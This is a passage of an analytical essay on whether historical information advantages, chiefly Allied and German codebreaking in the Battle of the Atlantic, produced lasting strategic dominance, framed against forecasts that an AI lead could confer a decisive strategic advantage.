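# Historical information-processing advantages and whether they produced lasting strategic dominance

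## What would count as a decisive information advantage

An information-processing advantage is a lead over rivals in collecting, decoding, counting, calculating or combining information. In the Second World War, for example, Allied codebreakers read high-grade Axis ciphers and produced the intelligence known as Ultra. American officials tabulated the 1890 census with punched cards. The US Navy later tracked Soviet submarines by sound, and trading firms have made money by reacting to prices a fraction of a second before their competitors. Historians still argue about how much some of these leads achieved.

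The question is current because some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to give one state or company a lead that nobody can overturn. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI far beyond human ability "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (*The Free World Must Prevail*, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. The key step in its argument is that a lead in AI compounds once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI.

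### Information as distinct from force, money and numbers

Armed forces have tried for decades to define this kind of lead. *Joint Vision 2020*, a US military planning document from 2000, used the term "information superiority" for the ability to gather, process and pass on information without interruption while exploiting or blocking an opponent's efforts to do the same. In a 2013 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence conceded that its own people did not agree on what information superiority was. The US Army's *ADP 3-13* (2023), a manual on the military uses of information, replaced the phrase with "information advantage". In its announcement, *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information*, the Army explained that a force has this advantage when it "holds the initiative" in understanding the situation, making decisions and affecting how others behave.

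The Army's wording may suit commanders, but it works poorly for history because it includes the result in the definition. A force that holds the initiative is already benefiting from its information, so the definition excludes the cases a historical study should look for, where a force had the advantage and achieved nothing with it. The 2000 wording is better for this purpose because it describes what a force can collect and process without assuming any result.

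An information advantage would be easy to isolate if two fleets had the same ships, fuel and crews, but only one knew the other's position. Whatever the informed fleet gained would come from that knowledge. Real cases are harder to separate from wealth, because money pays for listening stations and calculating machines, and a state with more clerks can count more forms. If one side knows more only because it spent ten times as much, its information lead is partly a lead in money. The US Army manual distinguishes informational, physical and human advantages for this sort of reason, but describes each as able to support the others.

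A decisive advantage also requires conversion, the turning of better information into results, which usually takes ships, troops, capital or customers. *Joint Vision 2020* acknowledges that superior information gives a force an edge only when commanders turn it into better decisions, and that this does not happen automatically. Thomas (2000), in *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority*, made the same point against the Pentagon by comparing its confident language of March 1999 with the problems that emerged in the Kosovo campaign.

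Some historians go further and rank information well below force. The British military historian John Keegan concluded in his 2003 book *Intelligence in War* that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". Warner, who reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, found the thesis sound but hardly new, since David Kahn, a leading historian of codebreaking, had called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" in 1991. Warner objected that the book covers intelligence for admirals and generals but skips the kind that national leaders use to set policy. That omission matters here because an information lead of little use in battle could still shape what a government decides to build, or whether it fights at all.

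### Battles, markets and world domination

People use the word "decisive" for information advantages with very different effects. In August 1914, units of the Russian 2nd Army invading East Prussia sent unencoded radio messages, which the Germans intercepted. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art and science of intelligence in war* counts this real-time knowledge among the causes of the Russian defeat at Tannenberg. It helped Germany win the battle, but Russia fought on for three more years and Germany lost the war.

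Winning a war requires more, and even a large general superiority may not be enough. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents by any measure and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled outsiders. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Mateusz partly admits, because no industrial state has much to gain from subduing the island. It does show that a technological lead doesn't guarantee the ability to impose one's will with acceptable losses and effort.

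Market leadership also differs from domination. A firm can make most of the sales in its industry for decades while it obeys courts, pays suppliers and leaves smaller competitors enough business to survive. Domination in commerce would mean the power to shut out every competitor at will, and a large market share does not by itself give a firm that power.

The term for the highest level, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of all others that it could dictate the future. A project would have a decisive strategic advantage if its superiority were "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The standard depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year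 1000 might be inadequate now.

An actor also needs more power to dominate others than to cause a catastrophe. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses a separate term, major strategic advantage, for enough power to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more. Nuclear weapons make domination harder still. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a decisive military advantage today would have to remove a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. That is partly an information problem, since a state has to find missiles and submarines before it can destroy them.

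Writers disagree about whether having a decisive strategic advantage requires being willing to use it. Bostrom's definition requires only the ability, so a state could have the advantage and leave it unused out of caution or conscience. Pimpale objects in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that an option nobody would ever take hardly counts. Pimpale's definition requires both the power and a plausible political will to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology while the holder continues its own development.

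The American nuclear monopoly shows why the choice of test matters. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Some senior American officers favoured a preventive war in the early Cold War, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise, and Dwight Eisenhower recoiled from the likely number of dead. The monopoly fails Pimpale's test because the United States lacked the will to exploit it. Whether it passes Bostrom's depends on whether a few early bombs could have beaten the Soviet Union, which is guesswork.

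Bostrom's definition is the better one for comparing historical leads because it distinguishes states that could have dominated but chose not to from states that never had the power to. The first case is evidence about politics, while the second is evidence about how much power the lead gave.

### Four questions for any lead

Measuring the size of a lead requires a unit, such as the share of enemy messages that codebreakers read or the hours they took to read them. Often the most useful unit is lead time, meaning how long a rival would need to reach the leader's current level. What people believed at the time is a bad guide to the size of a lead. In the late 1950s, well-informed Americans were sure, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pressed for an American missile build-up in response to this supposed "missile gap" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,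 2022).

Judging whether an information advantage was decisive requires identifying the ships, aircraft, money or sales force that the holder used to turn knowledge into a result, and then considering whether the same means would have produced much of that result without the advantage.

Whether an information advantage was decisive depends partly on how long it lasted and what ended it. Diffusion ends a lead when rivals gain the same capability by copying, buying, stealing or reinventing it. Publication speeds this up, and Bostrom suggested in a later paper that openness about AI source code and science could tighten the competition. A countermeasure makes the lead useless without matching it, as when an army that suspects eavesdropping stops using its radios. *Joint Vision 2020* predicted that opponents would buy much of the same technology on the commercial market and look for methods that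 avoided American strengths. It called information superiority "transitory in nature", and the Army's 2023 manual likewise describes information advantages as "often temporary".

One criterion is whether the advantage compounded, meaning that its holder used the gains to widen the lead. A company might, for example, spend the profits from a better machine on designing the next one. The length of a lead doesn't show whether it compounded, since a lead can last for decades simply because the rival hasn't noticed it.

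### A simple model of growth and erosion

A small equation helps to keep the last two questions together. It is an aid to thought, and nobody should mistake it for a measurement of any real case. Let *l* be the leader's margin over the nearest rival, as a proportion of the rival's capability, so that *l* = 1 means the leader can do twice as much. Suppose reinvestment widens the margin at a rate *r* and diffusion narrows it at a rate *d*. Then

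dl/dt = (r − d)l

If the lead starts at l₀, its size at time *t* is l(t) = l₀e^((r − d)t). The lead grows if *r* exceeds *d*, shrinks if *d* exceeds *r*, and stays constant if they are equal.

If *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5 a year, the net rate is −0.4 and the lead halves in ln 2 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years. After five years, less than a seventh of it remains. If *r* is 0.6 and *d* is unchanged, the net rate is +0.1 and the lead doubles in about 7 years. But a leader who starts 10 per cent ahead still needs about 23 years to become twice as capable as the rival, and both rates must hold steady throughout. A lead that compounds is therefore still far from dominance unless the net rate is high or the opening lead is large.

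The outcome also depends on a small difference between *r* and *d*. With *d* at 0.5, the lead halves in about 14 years if *r* is 0.45 and doubles in the same time if *r* is 0.55, a difference too small for historians to measure in either rate.

A growing lead can also be misleading if it is measured in the wrong unit. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a project which keeps its innovations to itself could pull steadily ahead of a world that shares them. Kokotajlo's follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, retracted a key step that had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in years. It compares the leader and the rival to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

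If the progress that everyone shares speeds up, the leader is ahead by less time. Suppose the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If the rival's capability grows at a rate of 0.1 a year, it reaches the leader's present level in about 7 years. At a rate of 1 a year, it takes about 8 months.

The equation omits countermeasures, so *l* can stay large after an opponent has made the information worthless. It also has no capacity limit, the point beyond which better information yields no further gain. A navy that already knows the position of every ship it can attack gains little from more precise positions. Finally, the equation's curve is smooth, whereas a real lead can disappear suddenly when an opponent changes a cipher or a spy reveals the method.

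### Why the evidence is hard to read

Secrecy makes an information advantage hard to assess. Keegan declined to judge the CIA's habit of combining espionage with covert action, arguing that outsiders cannot assess an agency that hides what it does. Warner thought this too deferential, because scholars had long been working through declassified accounts of the agency's early years. Warner's objection is reasonable for the 1940s, for which records are now fairly rich. Keegan's caution applies better to recent operations, which may be known only through leaks and official statements.

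Secrecy also distorts the historical record. An information advantage that a rival never discovered and its owner still uses will not appear there, so the record probably underrepresents the longest-lasting secret advantages.

Fame biases the record the other way, because authors choose episodes in which reading the enemy's communications was followed by something dramatic, and few write books about good information that went unused. A list of celebrated leads will therefore overstate what an ordinary one achieves. If even celebrated leads faded, that is stronger evidence against lasting dominance than the survival of one or two would be for it. The choice of period also matters. A Hoover Institution review faulted Keegan for stopping, in effect, at the end of the Second World War, just when intelligence was becoming more important to warfare than ever.

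Much of the testimony comes from participants, who know things that no document contains but also have reputations to protect. The Bulletin's account of the missile gap draws on Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, which appeared in 2017, some sixty years after the events. Even independent writers may depend on insiders. According to the Hoover review, when Keegan was a reporter, his newspaper's editors and the intelligence services both approved his "informal" meetings with intelligence officials.

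The hardest part of judging what an information lead achieved is estimating what would have happened without it, and opening every archive would not solve that problem. Keegan includes the 1942 battle of Midway in his case that intelligence is secondary, while other writers cite it as proof that intelligence can be decisive. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about how the battle would have gone without the intelligence. The nuclear monopoly leads to the same kind of dispute. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and added that nobody can falsify alternate history.

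Counterfactual estimates are more reliable when their scope is narrow. An analyst can estimate how many more ships a navy would have lost in a given six months without decrypted messages, particularly if the codebreakers temporarily lost the ability to read them and records show the losses before, during and after that gap. Even then, weather, tactics and the number of escorts may have changed at the same time. Estimating how many years the whole war would have lasted also requires guessing every decision that both sides would have made differently.

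## Codebreaking in the Battle of the Atlantic

An interruption in British codebreaking during the Battle of the Atlantic allows a narrow counterfactual estimate of its effect. From June 1941 British codebreakers read the radio messages of German submarines, or U-boats, in the North Atlantic. They lost the ability to do so in February 1942 and regained it that December. For much of the same period German codebreakers read Allied messages about convoys, until a new cipher stopped them in June 1943. Each side therefore had an information-processing advantage that can be compared with the record of sinkings.

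The battle was a contest over supplies. Britain imported about half its food and most of the resources it needed for war, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the campaign. Merchant ships crossed the ocean in convoys with naval escorts. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, responded with "wolfpacks". He spread the boats in a line across a convoy's expected route, and the first to sight the convoy followed it and reported by radio while headquarters called in the others. The boats usually attacked on the surface at night.

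Finding a convoy was often the hardest part of attacking it. *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954), written for the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, explains why. About seven convoys at a time were crossing 3,000,000 square miles of ocean, where the Germans kept an average of 35 U-boats. A U-boat that searched a strip 20 miles wide at a relative speed of 10 knots would cover 4,800 square miles a day. Thirty-five boats would cover 168,000, and with one convoy to every 430,000 square miles, they would make about 12 sightings a month. Even that estimate was optimistic, and each sighting would be by a lone boat with little chance of help. The Germans could search a small area with many boats if they knew a convoy's route, and the British could reroute the convoy if they knew where the boats were.

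### How Enigma worked and how Britain read it

The German navy enciphered its messages on a version of Enigma, a machine about the size of a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, each wired to replace every letter with another. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different path, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. The rotors moved with each keystroke, so pressing the same key twice usually gave two different letters. A recipient whose machine had the same settings could type in the enciphered text and read the original from the lamps.

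Security depended on the number of possible settings. Naval operators used three rotors out of eight, which allows 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. The rotors could start in 26³ = 17,576 positions, and ten cables could connect the plugboard in about 150 trillion ways. Multiplying these gives roughly 9 × 10²⁰ settings, without counting the adjustable rings on the rotors. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) gives British, German and American views of the campaign. In it, Jürgen Rohwer, a naval historian who had served in the German navy, explained that the Germans expected any enemy success against so many combinations to come too late to be useful.

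Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma before the war, and French intelligence had obtained cipher documents from a German traitor. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country estate outside London, built on both. They broke some German air force ciphers in the spring of 1940, but the naval cipher, which used extra rotors, took another year. In May 1941 the Royal Navy captured U-110 with its Enigma machine and instructions, and the codebreakers were soon reading the main naval cipher with little delay.

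When captured settings expired, Bletchley Park had to work out each new set itself. The codebreakers started from a crib, a guess at the German words behind a stretch of enciphered text. Weather reports and stock phrases made good cribs because the Germans sent them often. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, which ruled out many of the places where a crib might fit. The codebreakers set up the crib on a bombe, an electromechanical machine that ran through the rotor positions and stopped at any that could have turned the crib into the enciphered text. A wrong assumption about one plugboard connection led to contradictions elsewhere, so the bombe could reject huge numbers of plugboard settings without trying each one.

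### From decrypts to new routes

The messages were valuable because Dönitz ran the campaign by radio. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an internal history by the US Navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G, calls the German system "operational bookkeeping by radio". A U-boat usually received its destination only after putting to sea. It reported when it had cleared the Bay of Biscay, then received orders to join a patrol line at a given time and place. The captain needed permission to depart from those orders and had to include the remaining fuel in every message. Rohwer put the daily average of U-boat radio messages at 473 in 1941 and 2,563 in 1943.

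Decrypts went to the Submarine Tracking Room at the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy. Rodger Winn ran the room, with Patrick Beesly as his deputy. The staff plotted U-boat positions by combining decrypts with sightings, photographs and direction-finding, which estimates a transmitter's position from bearings taken at several stations. If a patrol line lay across a convoy's path, the Admiralty recommended a new route. In the western half of the Atlantic, the Navy Department in Washington sent the order to the escort commander.

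The wider intelligence centre that included the room could send its conclusions straight to ships and commands. British naval codebreakers had lacked that authority in the First World War. After the battle of Jutland in 1916, they deciphered the German fleet's route home, but the operations staff did not understand its importance and did not pass it to the British commander. Beesly thought Britain would otherwise have won a second Trafalgar. That is speculation, but the Admiralty clearly failed to act on what its codebreakers had found. The US Navy, which had no equivalent centre, also made little use of intelligence in January 1942, when the Admiralty warned Washington that U-boats were heading for the American coast.

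Convoy SC 48, which sailed from Canada in October 1941, shows how the routing worked and how it could fail. On 6 October U-boat headquarters radioed several boats a heading point south-east of Greenland. Bletchley Park deciphered the message on the night of the 8th, and the point lay exactly on the convoy's route. The Admiralty recommended a turn to the south, and the escort commander received new instructions on the 10th. Later that day headquarters gave the U-boats new positions, which the British deciphered on the 12th, and the convoy turned again. By the 14th the Tracking Room knew precisely which areas the boats were to occupy. Early the next morning U-553 met the convoy by chance while travelling to its place in a line that headquarters had ordered only a few hours earlier. U-boats sank nine of the convoy's ships in the battle that followed.

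Beesly considered intelligence more than 48 hours old likely to be useful only as background. In two days a convoy making 9 knots covers about 430 nautical miles, and Dönitz was constantly moving the patrol lines. Late decrypts could also mislead historians. The Tracking Room's report on convoys ON 202 and ONS 18, from September 1943, gave Rohwer the impression that the Allies had complete and current information. Operational records showed that the decrypts became available only after five days. This was still two days before the planned German attack, but the Germans had changed their orders after two days.

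The Allied lead looks smaller if only traffic read within 48 hours is counted. According to OP-20-G's records, codebreakers eventually read the U-boat traffic for 233 of the 289 days from December 1942 to mid-September 1943 (81 per cent), but they read it within two days for only 61 of them (21 per cent). Even a prompt decrypt might not reveal a position, because from November 1941 the Germans disguised their map references with a second code, which sometimes took days to solve. Old messages still helped the Tracking Room learn which boats were at sea and how their commanders behaved. Delays became much shorter from November 1943 and averaged about a day for most of the following ten months.

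### What happened when the decrypts stopped

Rohwer found that U-boats intercepted 4 per cent of North Atlantic convoys from June to August 1941, when Bletchley Park was reading their signals without delay. The figure rose to 18 per cent over the rest of 1941, when decrypts came after short delays, and to 34 per cent in the second half of 1942, when there were no decrypts. An average of 24 U-boats were on the convoy routes in that period, only a few more than in late 1941, so growth in the fleet explains little of the rise.

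The blackout began when the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a separate cipher, Triton, and a machine with a fourth rotor. It did little harm at first because most of the boats were off the Americas, where they hunted alone and sent fewer operational signals. U-boats sank more than 600,000 tons of shipping in June 1942, but better routing of ocean convoys would have saved little of it. The total losses for 1942 therefore do not measure the harm the blackout did.

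Even the second half of the year cannot be compared cleanly with 1941, because the Allies kept sending convoys along nearly the same routes. In a January 1943 war diary entry quoted by Behrens, U-boat headquarters called it "quite inexplicable" that the English had done this for six months. This was partly because of fuel. Convoys had stopped using Iceland as a relay point for escorts, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the smaller warships could only just cross between Newfoundland and Northern Ireland by a direct route. They could not have made long detours even if the Tracking Room had known where every U-boat was. Some of the increase from 18 to 34 per cent must therefore be due to predictable routes, though nobody has worked out how much.

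Comparing losses is harder still. Canadian groups escorted about 30 per cent of transatlantic convoys in the second half of 1942, but those convoys suffered 80 per cent of the mid-ocean losses. Most of these convoys were slow, and their escorts lacked modern radar and direction-finding sets. Those conditions would have increased losses regardless of what Bletchley Park was reading.

Decrypts resumed in December 1942. According to Rohwer, the average number of U-boats rose to 40 in January 1943, but the share of convoys they sighted fell to 20 per cent. OP-20-G found that in January and February the Germans formed patrol lines for 16 expected convoys and met only four. But the Allies had also begun to scatter their routes, the weather was exceptionally bad, and German codebreakers had just gone about three weeks without useful news of North Atlantic convoys. The new routing was probably partly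 a result of access to Triton, but the weather and the gap in German intelligence were not. Rohwer described the reading of messages in January as "very often current", whereas OP-20-G's table shows only five days of that month's traffic read within two days.

Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who later argued that Ultra shortened the war, measured the earlier success in tonnage. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), he reported that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, and 120,000 a month in the second half of the year. He cited a calculation that about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, had been saved after allowing for the growing number of U-boats. The fall in monthly losses accounts for only 972,000 tons over six months. The other half a million tons depends on an assumption about how much the additional U-boats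 would have sunk.

Hinsley attributed this victory "entirely" to Ultra, which is too strong. A new Canadian escort force based in Newfoundland closed the last gap in transatlantic escort in June 1941, and American warships joined in September. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley credited Ultra with the transfer too, because decrypts had helped the British sink Axis supply ships there, but routing convoys around U-boats did not cause it. OP-20-G credited the improvement to evasive routing and to the escorts and aircraft based in Iceland. Rohwer's interception rates are better evidence for the value of decrypts than Hinsley's tonnage, because routing works by preventing contact, while sinkings also depend heavily on how the escorts respond after contact. The rates for 1941 are especially persuasive, since interceptions were rarest when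 the delays were shortest.

### What the Germans read

The German navy's radio intelligence service, the B-Dienst, also had successes. Its most valuable target was Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British, Canadian and American navies shared for messages about convoys. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, it was a book code with a second, mathematical layer of encipherment, and the B-Dienst attacked it largely by hand. To encipher a message, an Allied clerk replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then disguised those numbers with figures from a separate table.

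The system was secure only if clerks rarely reused the same part of the table. Convoy messages were so numerous that clerks reused it often, and the Germans could remove the disguising figures by comparing two or three messages that shared them. The Germans had also obtained copies of the codebook. The contents of the messages were easy to guess because each convoy generated the same series about its sailing, its route, the relief of its escorts and the rendezvous for ships that fell behind. When the Allies issued a new codebook, the B-Dienst needed five to seven months to make good progress again.

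By the end of 1941 Dönitz had learned the convoys' timetable and usual routes, largely from decrypts. For nearly two years his headquarters used this knowledge to place most patrol lines where convoys were likely to be most concentrated. Decrypts could also give a particular convoy's exact position or a change in its course. This information went out of date as quickly as that in British decrypts, and Rohwer estimated that in early 1943 only 6 to 10 per cent of these decrypts arrived in time to be of operational value.

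When convoy ON 166 crossed the Atlantic, each side was reading the other's orders. On 16 February 1943 the B-Dienst deciphered the position of an eastbound convoy, HX 226, and U-boat headquarters moved two groups of U-boats to meet it. Bletchley Park deciphered that order the next day, and the Allies sent HX 226 north of the U-boats and the westbound ON 166 south of them. The B-Dienst then found ON 166, and Dönitz formed a long line of U-boats across both of its possible routes. Bletchley Park deciphered this order on the 19th, and the convoy turned south again. The Germans deciphered the new direction, and headquarters placed four more boats in the convoy's path. The British deciphered that order on the 20th, but U-604 had already made contact. By Rohwer's count, the U-boats sank 15 ships over six days and lost two boats.

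### Estimating the cost of German codebreaking

After the war, Behrens used the captured diary of U-boat headquarters to estimate how many ships the Allies had lost because of the B-Dienst. The study covered 266 convoys between North America and Britain from July 1942 to March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943, when the U-boats had abandoned the route. Behrens counted a convoy as compromised if the diary mentioned decrypted messages in connection with German plans against it. By this definition, 39 were compromised: only 3 of the 100 convoys in the second half of 1942, 21 of the 79 between January and May 1943, and 15 of the 87 after the U-boats returned in September.

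Behrens then calculated how effectively the U-boats searched. Let *C* be the number of convoys they contacted, *T* the number of days U-boats spent in the area, *N* the average number of convoys there and *A* its size. Then

C = QTN/A

where *Q* is the search rate, the area one U-boat effectively covered in a day. The rate was 3,950 square miles against compromised convoys and 1,900 against the rest. The crews could not see twice as far when headquarters had a decrypt. They were waiting in a better place, and the formula expresses that advantage as extra area searched.

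To estimate what would have happened without decrypts, Behrens applied the lower rate to every convoy. The U-boats spent 18,666 days in the area, with an average of 6.6 convoys present, so the expected number of contacts was

1,900 × 18,666 × 6.6 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 78

The actual number was 91. U-boats sank 174 ships from the 68 uncompromised convoys they contacted, or 2.56 per contact. At that rate, 78 contacts would have led to about 199 sinkings. The U-boats actually sank 263 ships, so German codebreaking accounted for about 64 of the losses, or nearly a quarter.

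The 13 extra contacts account for only about half of those 64 ships. The rest comes from heavier losses per contact, which averaged 3.9 ships for compromised convoys and 2.56 for the others. Behrens presumed that good intelligence had allowed headquarters to gather more U-boats for the attack. That is plausible, but other differences between the two groups of convoys could also explain the heavier losses.

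The estimate may be too low. Headquarters surely learned some useful things about convoys from decrypts without the diary recording the source, and Behrens thought the true loss might be 100 ships. The baseline of 1,900 square miles also includes some benefit from codebreaking, because the Germans had used earlier decrypts to choose their patrol areas.

The estimate of 64 ships may also be too high. When Dönitz sent most of the boats after compromised convoys, other convoys had a better chance of passing unseen, which lowered the search rate against them. Without decrypts, those boats would have been searching for other targets. Behrens suggested that a realistic rate might be above 2,000. Using 2,000 in the formula reduces the estimate to about 53 ships, and using 2,500, the rate against uncompromised convoys in late 1942, reduces it to zero. The late 1942 rate is a poor baseline for the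 whole period, since convoys then kept to fixed routes and had less air protection. Still, the estimate should not be quoted as a count of ships lost when changing one uncertain number can reduce it to zero. It also rests on a small sample, as U-boats successfully attacked only one of the three convoys compromised in late 1942, sinking 16 ships from it.

German search rates did not rise either when the B-Dienst began reading more Allied signals. Between late 1942 and early 1943, the proportion of compromised convoys rose from 3 to 27 per cent, but the U-boats' overall search rate fell from 2,650 to 2,050 square miles a day. The share of convoys they contacted rose from 37 to 48 per cent only because more U-boats were at sea. Behrens attributed the fall in the search rate to bad weather, more varied Allied routes and stronger air patrols. The Allies' renewed access to Triton probably contributed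 too, but Behrens's data could not isolate its effect.

The Germans had also reached a limit on how many convoys they could attack. In early May 1943 about 40 U-boats, almost the whole North Atlantic force, chased a single convoy from Iceland towards Newfoundland. Even if the B-Dienst had located another convoy, it could have been safe for more than a week, because the boats needed to refuel or be replaced after the battle.

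### The crisis of March 1943 and the defeat in May

The Allies had reached a capacity limit of their own in March. With 60 or more U-boats on the convoy routes, there was often no clear path for a convoy, and Hinsley wrote that the size of the U-boat fleet had made evasive routing impossible. Bletchley Park also could not read the U-boats' traffic from early in the month until about the 20th, because the Germans had changed the code for the weather reports that the codebreakers used to find the daily settings. Rohwer blamed the fourth rotor, but that had come into use with Triton a year earlier.

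In the first three weeks of March U-boats intercepted every transatlantic convoy and attacked half of them. In the largest battle, 40 U-boats sank 21 ships from convoys SC 122 and HX 229. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* traced some of this success to the B-Dienst. On 13 March the Allies ordered HX 229 to turn east at a certain point, and the next day U-boat headquarters abruptly sent a group of boats east at high speed. OP-20-G concluded that the Germans had probably read part of the order. But they did not know the convoy's exact position and kept placing their patrol lines a few miles too far north. The boat that found HX 229 had left the group and was on its way to refuel.

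The Allies began to win within weeks. They brought in very-long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers to cover the middle of the ocean, and groups of extra warships to reinforce threatened convoys. The escorts had ten-centimetre radar, which could find a surfaced U-boat in darkness or fog, and direction-finding sets that could locate a boat as it reported by radio. The table gives Behrens's figures for the North Atlantic.

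| Month in 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

Land-based aircraft sank 30 of the 60 U-boats, surface ships sank 27 and carrier aircraft sank three.

The battle around convoy ONS 5 is the best evidence that good information was no longer enough for the Germans. In late April, Bletchley Park temporarily lost the ability to read U-boat traffic, while the B-Dienst was reading Allied convoy messages well. U-boat headquarters put at least 40 boats in the convoy's path, and they sank ten ships on 4 and 5 May. In the fog that followed, the U-boats struggled to find targets while the escorts tracked them by radar. The Germans lost seven boats in one night, two of them in a collision. On 24 May Dönitz admitted defeat and withdrew the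 packs from the North Atlantic.

During these months, the Allies used decrypts to attack U-boats as well as avoid them. With more warships and aircraft available, the British could steer some convoys clear of the U-boats and send others, heavily reinforced, straight at them. From June, American carriers used decrypts to find U-boats, especially where they met to refuel. OP-20-G estimated that Ultra directly helped the US Navy sink about 63 U-boats from January 1943, and indirectly helped it sink some 30 more.

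Rohwer ranked Ultra first among the factors that decided the battle in the spring of 1943. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, thought it secondary to the fighting, consistent with the broader argument of *Intelligence in War*. He cited the naval historian Clay Blair's finding that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. But losses were much higher in the worst weeks. In the first twenty days of March 1943, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. At other times, many ships arrived safely because the Tracking Room had moved them out of danger. Keegan has the better case for May, when aircraft, radar and experienced escorts defeated the U-boats around ONS 5 even though the Germans had better intelligence about where the convoys and wolfpacks were.

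### How cipher changes ended each lead

The Germans ended Britain's first lead without knowing it existed. Rohwer explained that the German navy introduced Triton because radio traffic was growing and the navy wanted fewer messages to share the same settings. The navy also feared that an enemy might be reading its messages and took further precautions, including a new codebook for short signals, but it kept using Enigma. Bletchley Park took about ten months to read Triton, helped by codebooks that British sailors had recovered from the sinking U-559 in October 1942.

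The Allies took too long to act on evidence that the Germans were reading Naval Cipher No. 3. The British had recorded some of this evidence before 1943. On 26 February 1943, after the attack on ON 166, OP-20-G warned the US naval command that the German movements looked suspicious. The movements did not prove that the Germans were reading the cipher, because they might have learned about a convoy from an aircraft, an agent or its own radio signals. The most revealing German messages were hard to read because they had a second layer of encipherment, and OP-20-G's analysts had no access to the Allied convoy files they needed for comparison.

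In May the Allies finally matched a German message about convoy HX 237 to one of their own. The German message gave the convoy's position at a particular time on 6 May and its speed as 9.3 knots. An Allied escort had used Naval Cipher No. 3 to report a position less than two miles away at exactly the same time, and a speed of 9.5 knots. The Allies had discovered largely through their own codebreaking that the Germans were reading this cipher, and they replaced it on 10 June.

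The Germans also had a chance to discover that their ciphers had been broken, because the B-Dienst deciphered the Allies' daily estimates of where the U-boats were. But American officers acted on Ultra only when they also had a sighting or a direction-finding report to explain how they had found a boat. German security experts repeatedly assured Dönitz that the naval ciphers were unbreakable, and U-boat headquarters looked to Allied radar and stray emissions from its own equipment to explain how the Allies were finding the boats.

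By mid-September the B-Dienst had broken part of the replacement cipher, but it recovered little more than rendezvous points and routes for stragglers. The Allies ended that in December by giving positions relative to reference points the Germans could not identify. Losing the convoy cipher cannot explain the defeat in May, because Dönitz had withdrawn the U-boats more than two weeks before the cipher changed. The loss probably did make their return in September harder. But compared with late 1942, the U-boats' search rate had fallen by only about a third, while their sinkings for a given number of boats and convoys had fallen by more than four-fifths. Most of the decline in sinkings therefore came from what happened after the U-boats found a convoy.

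The second British lead lasted until the end of the war, but by late 1944 it produced less intelligence. U-boats had begun to operate alone near the British coast and sent fewer signals. Many had a schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesel engines underwater, so aircraft seldom saw them. Dönitz also introduced ciphers for officers only and for single ships, which Bletchley Park could not break quickly enough. Beesly thought the results would have been extremely serious if Germany had brought its new types of U-boat into service as planned.

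## How much codebreaking changed the outcome of the Second World War

Decrypts saved ships in the Atlantic, but showing that they shortened the war takes a much longer argument. Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, made that argument in his 1992 lecture. He thought historians could establish Ultra's direct influence fairly accurately, because the archives show when a decrypt reached a commander, what else the commander knew and what orders followed. Historians can only estimate its effect on the whole war by asking what would have happened without it. Hinsley called such counterfactual exercises difficult and even "dubious", but saw no other way to grasp Ultra's importance.

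### Hinsley's case for a shorter war

Hinsley concluded that the Allies would have won the war without Ultra, but much later. Britain had survived with little benefit from it before June 1941. The Soviet Union then withstood the first German offensives, and the United States entered the war that December.

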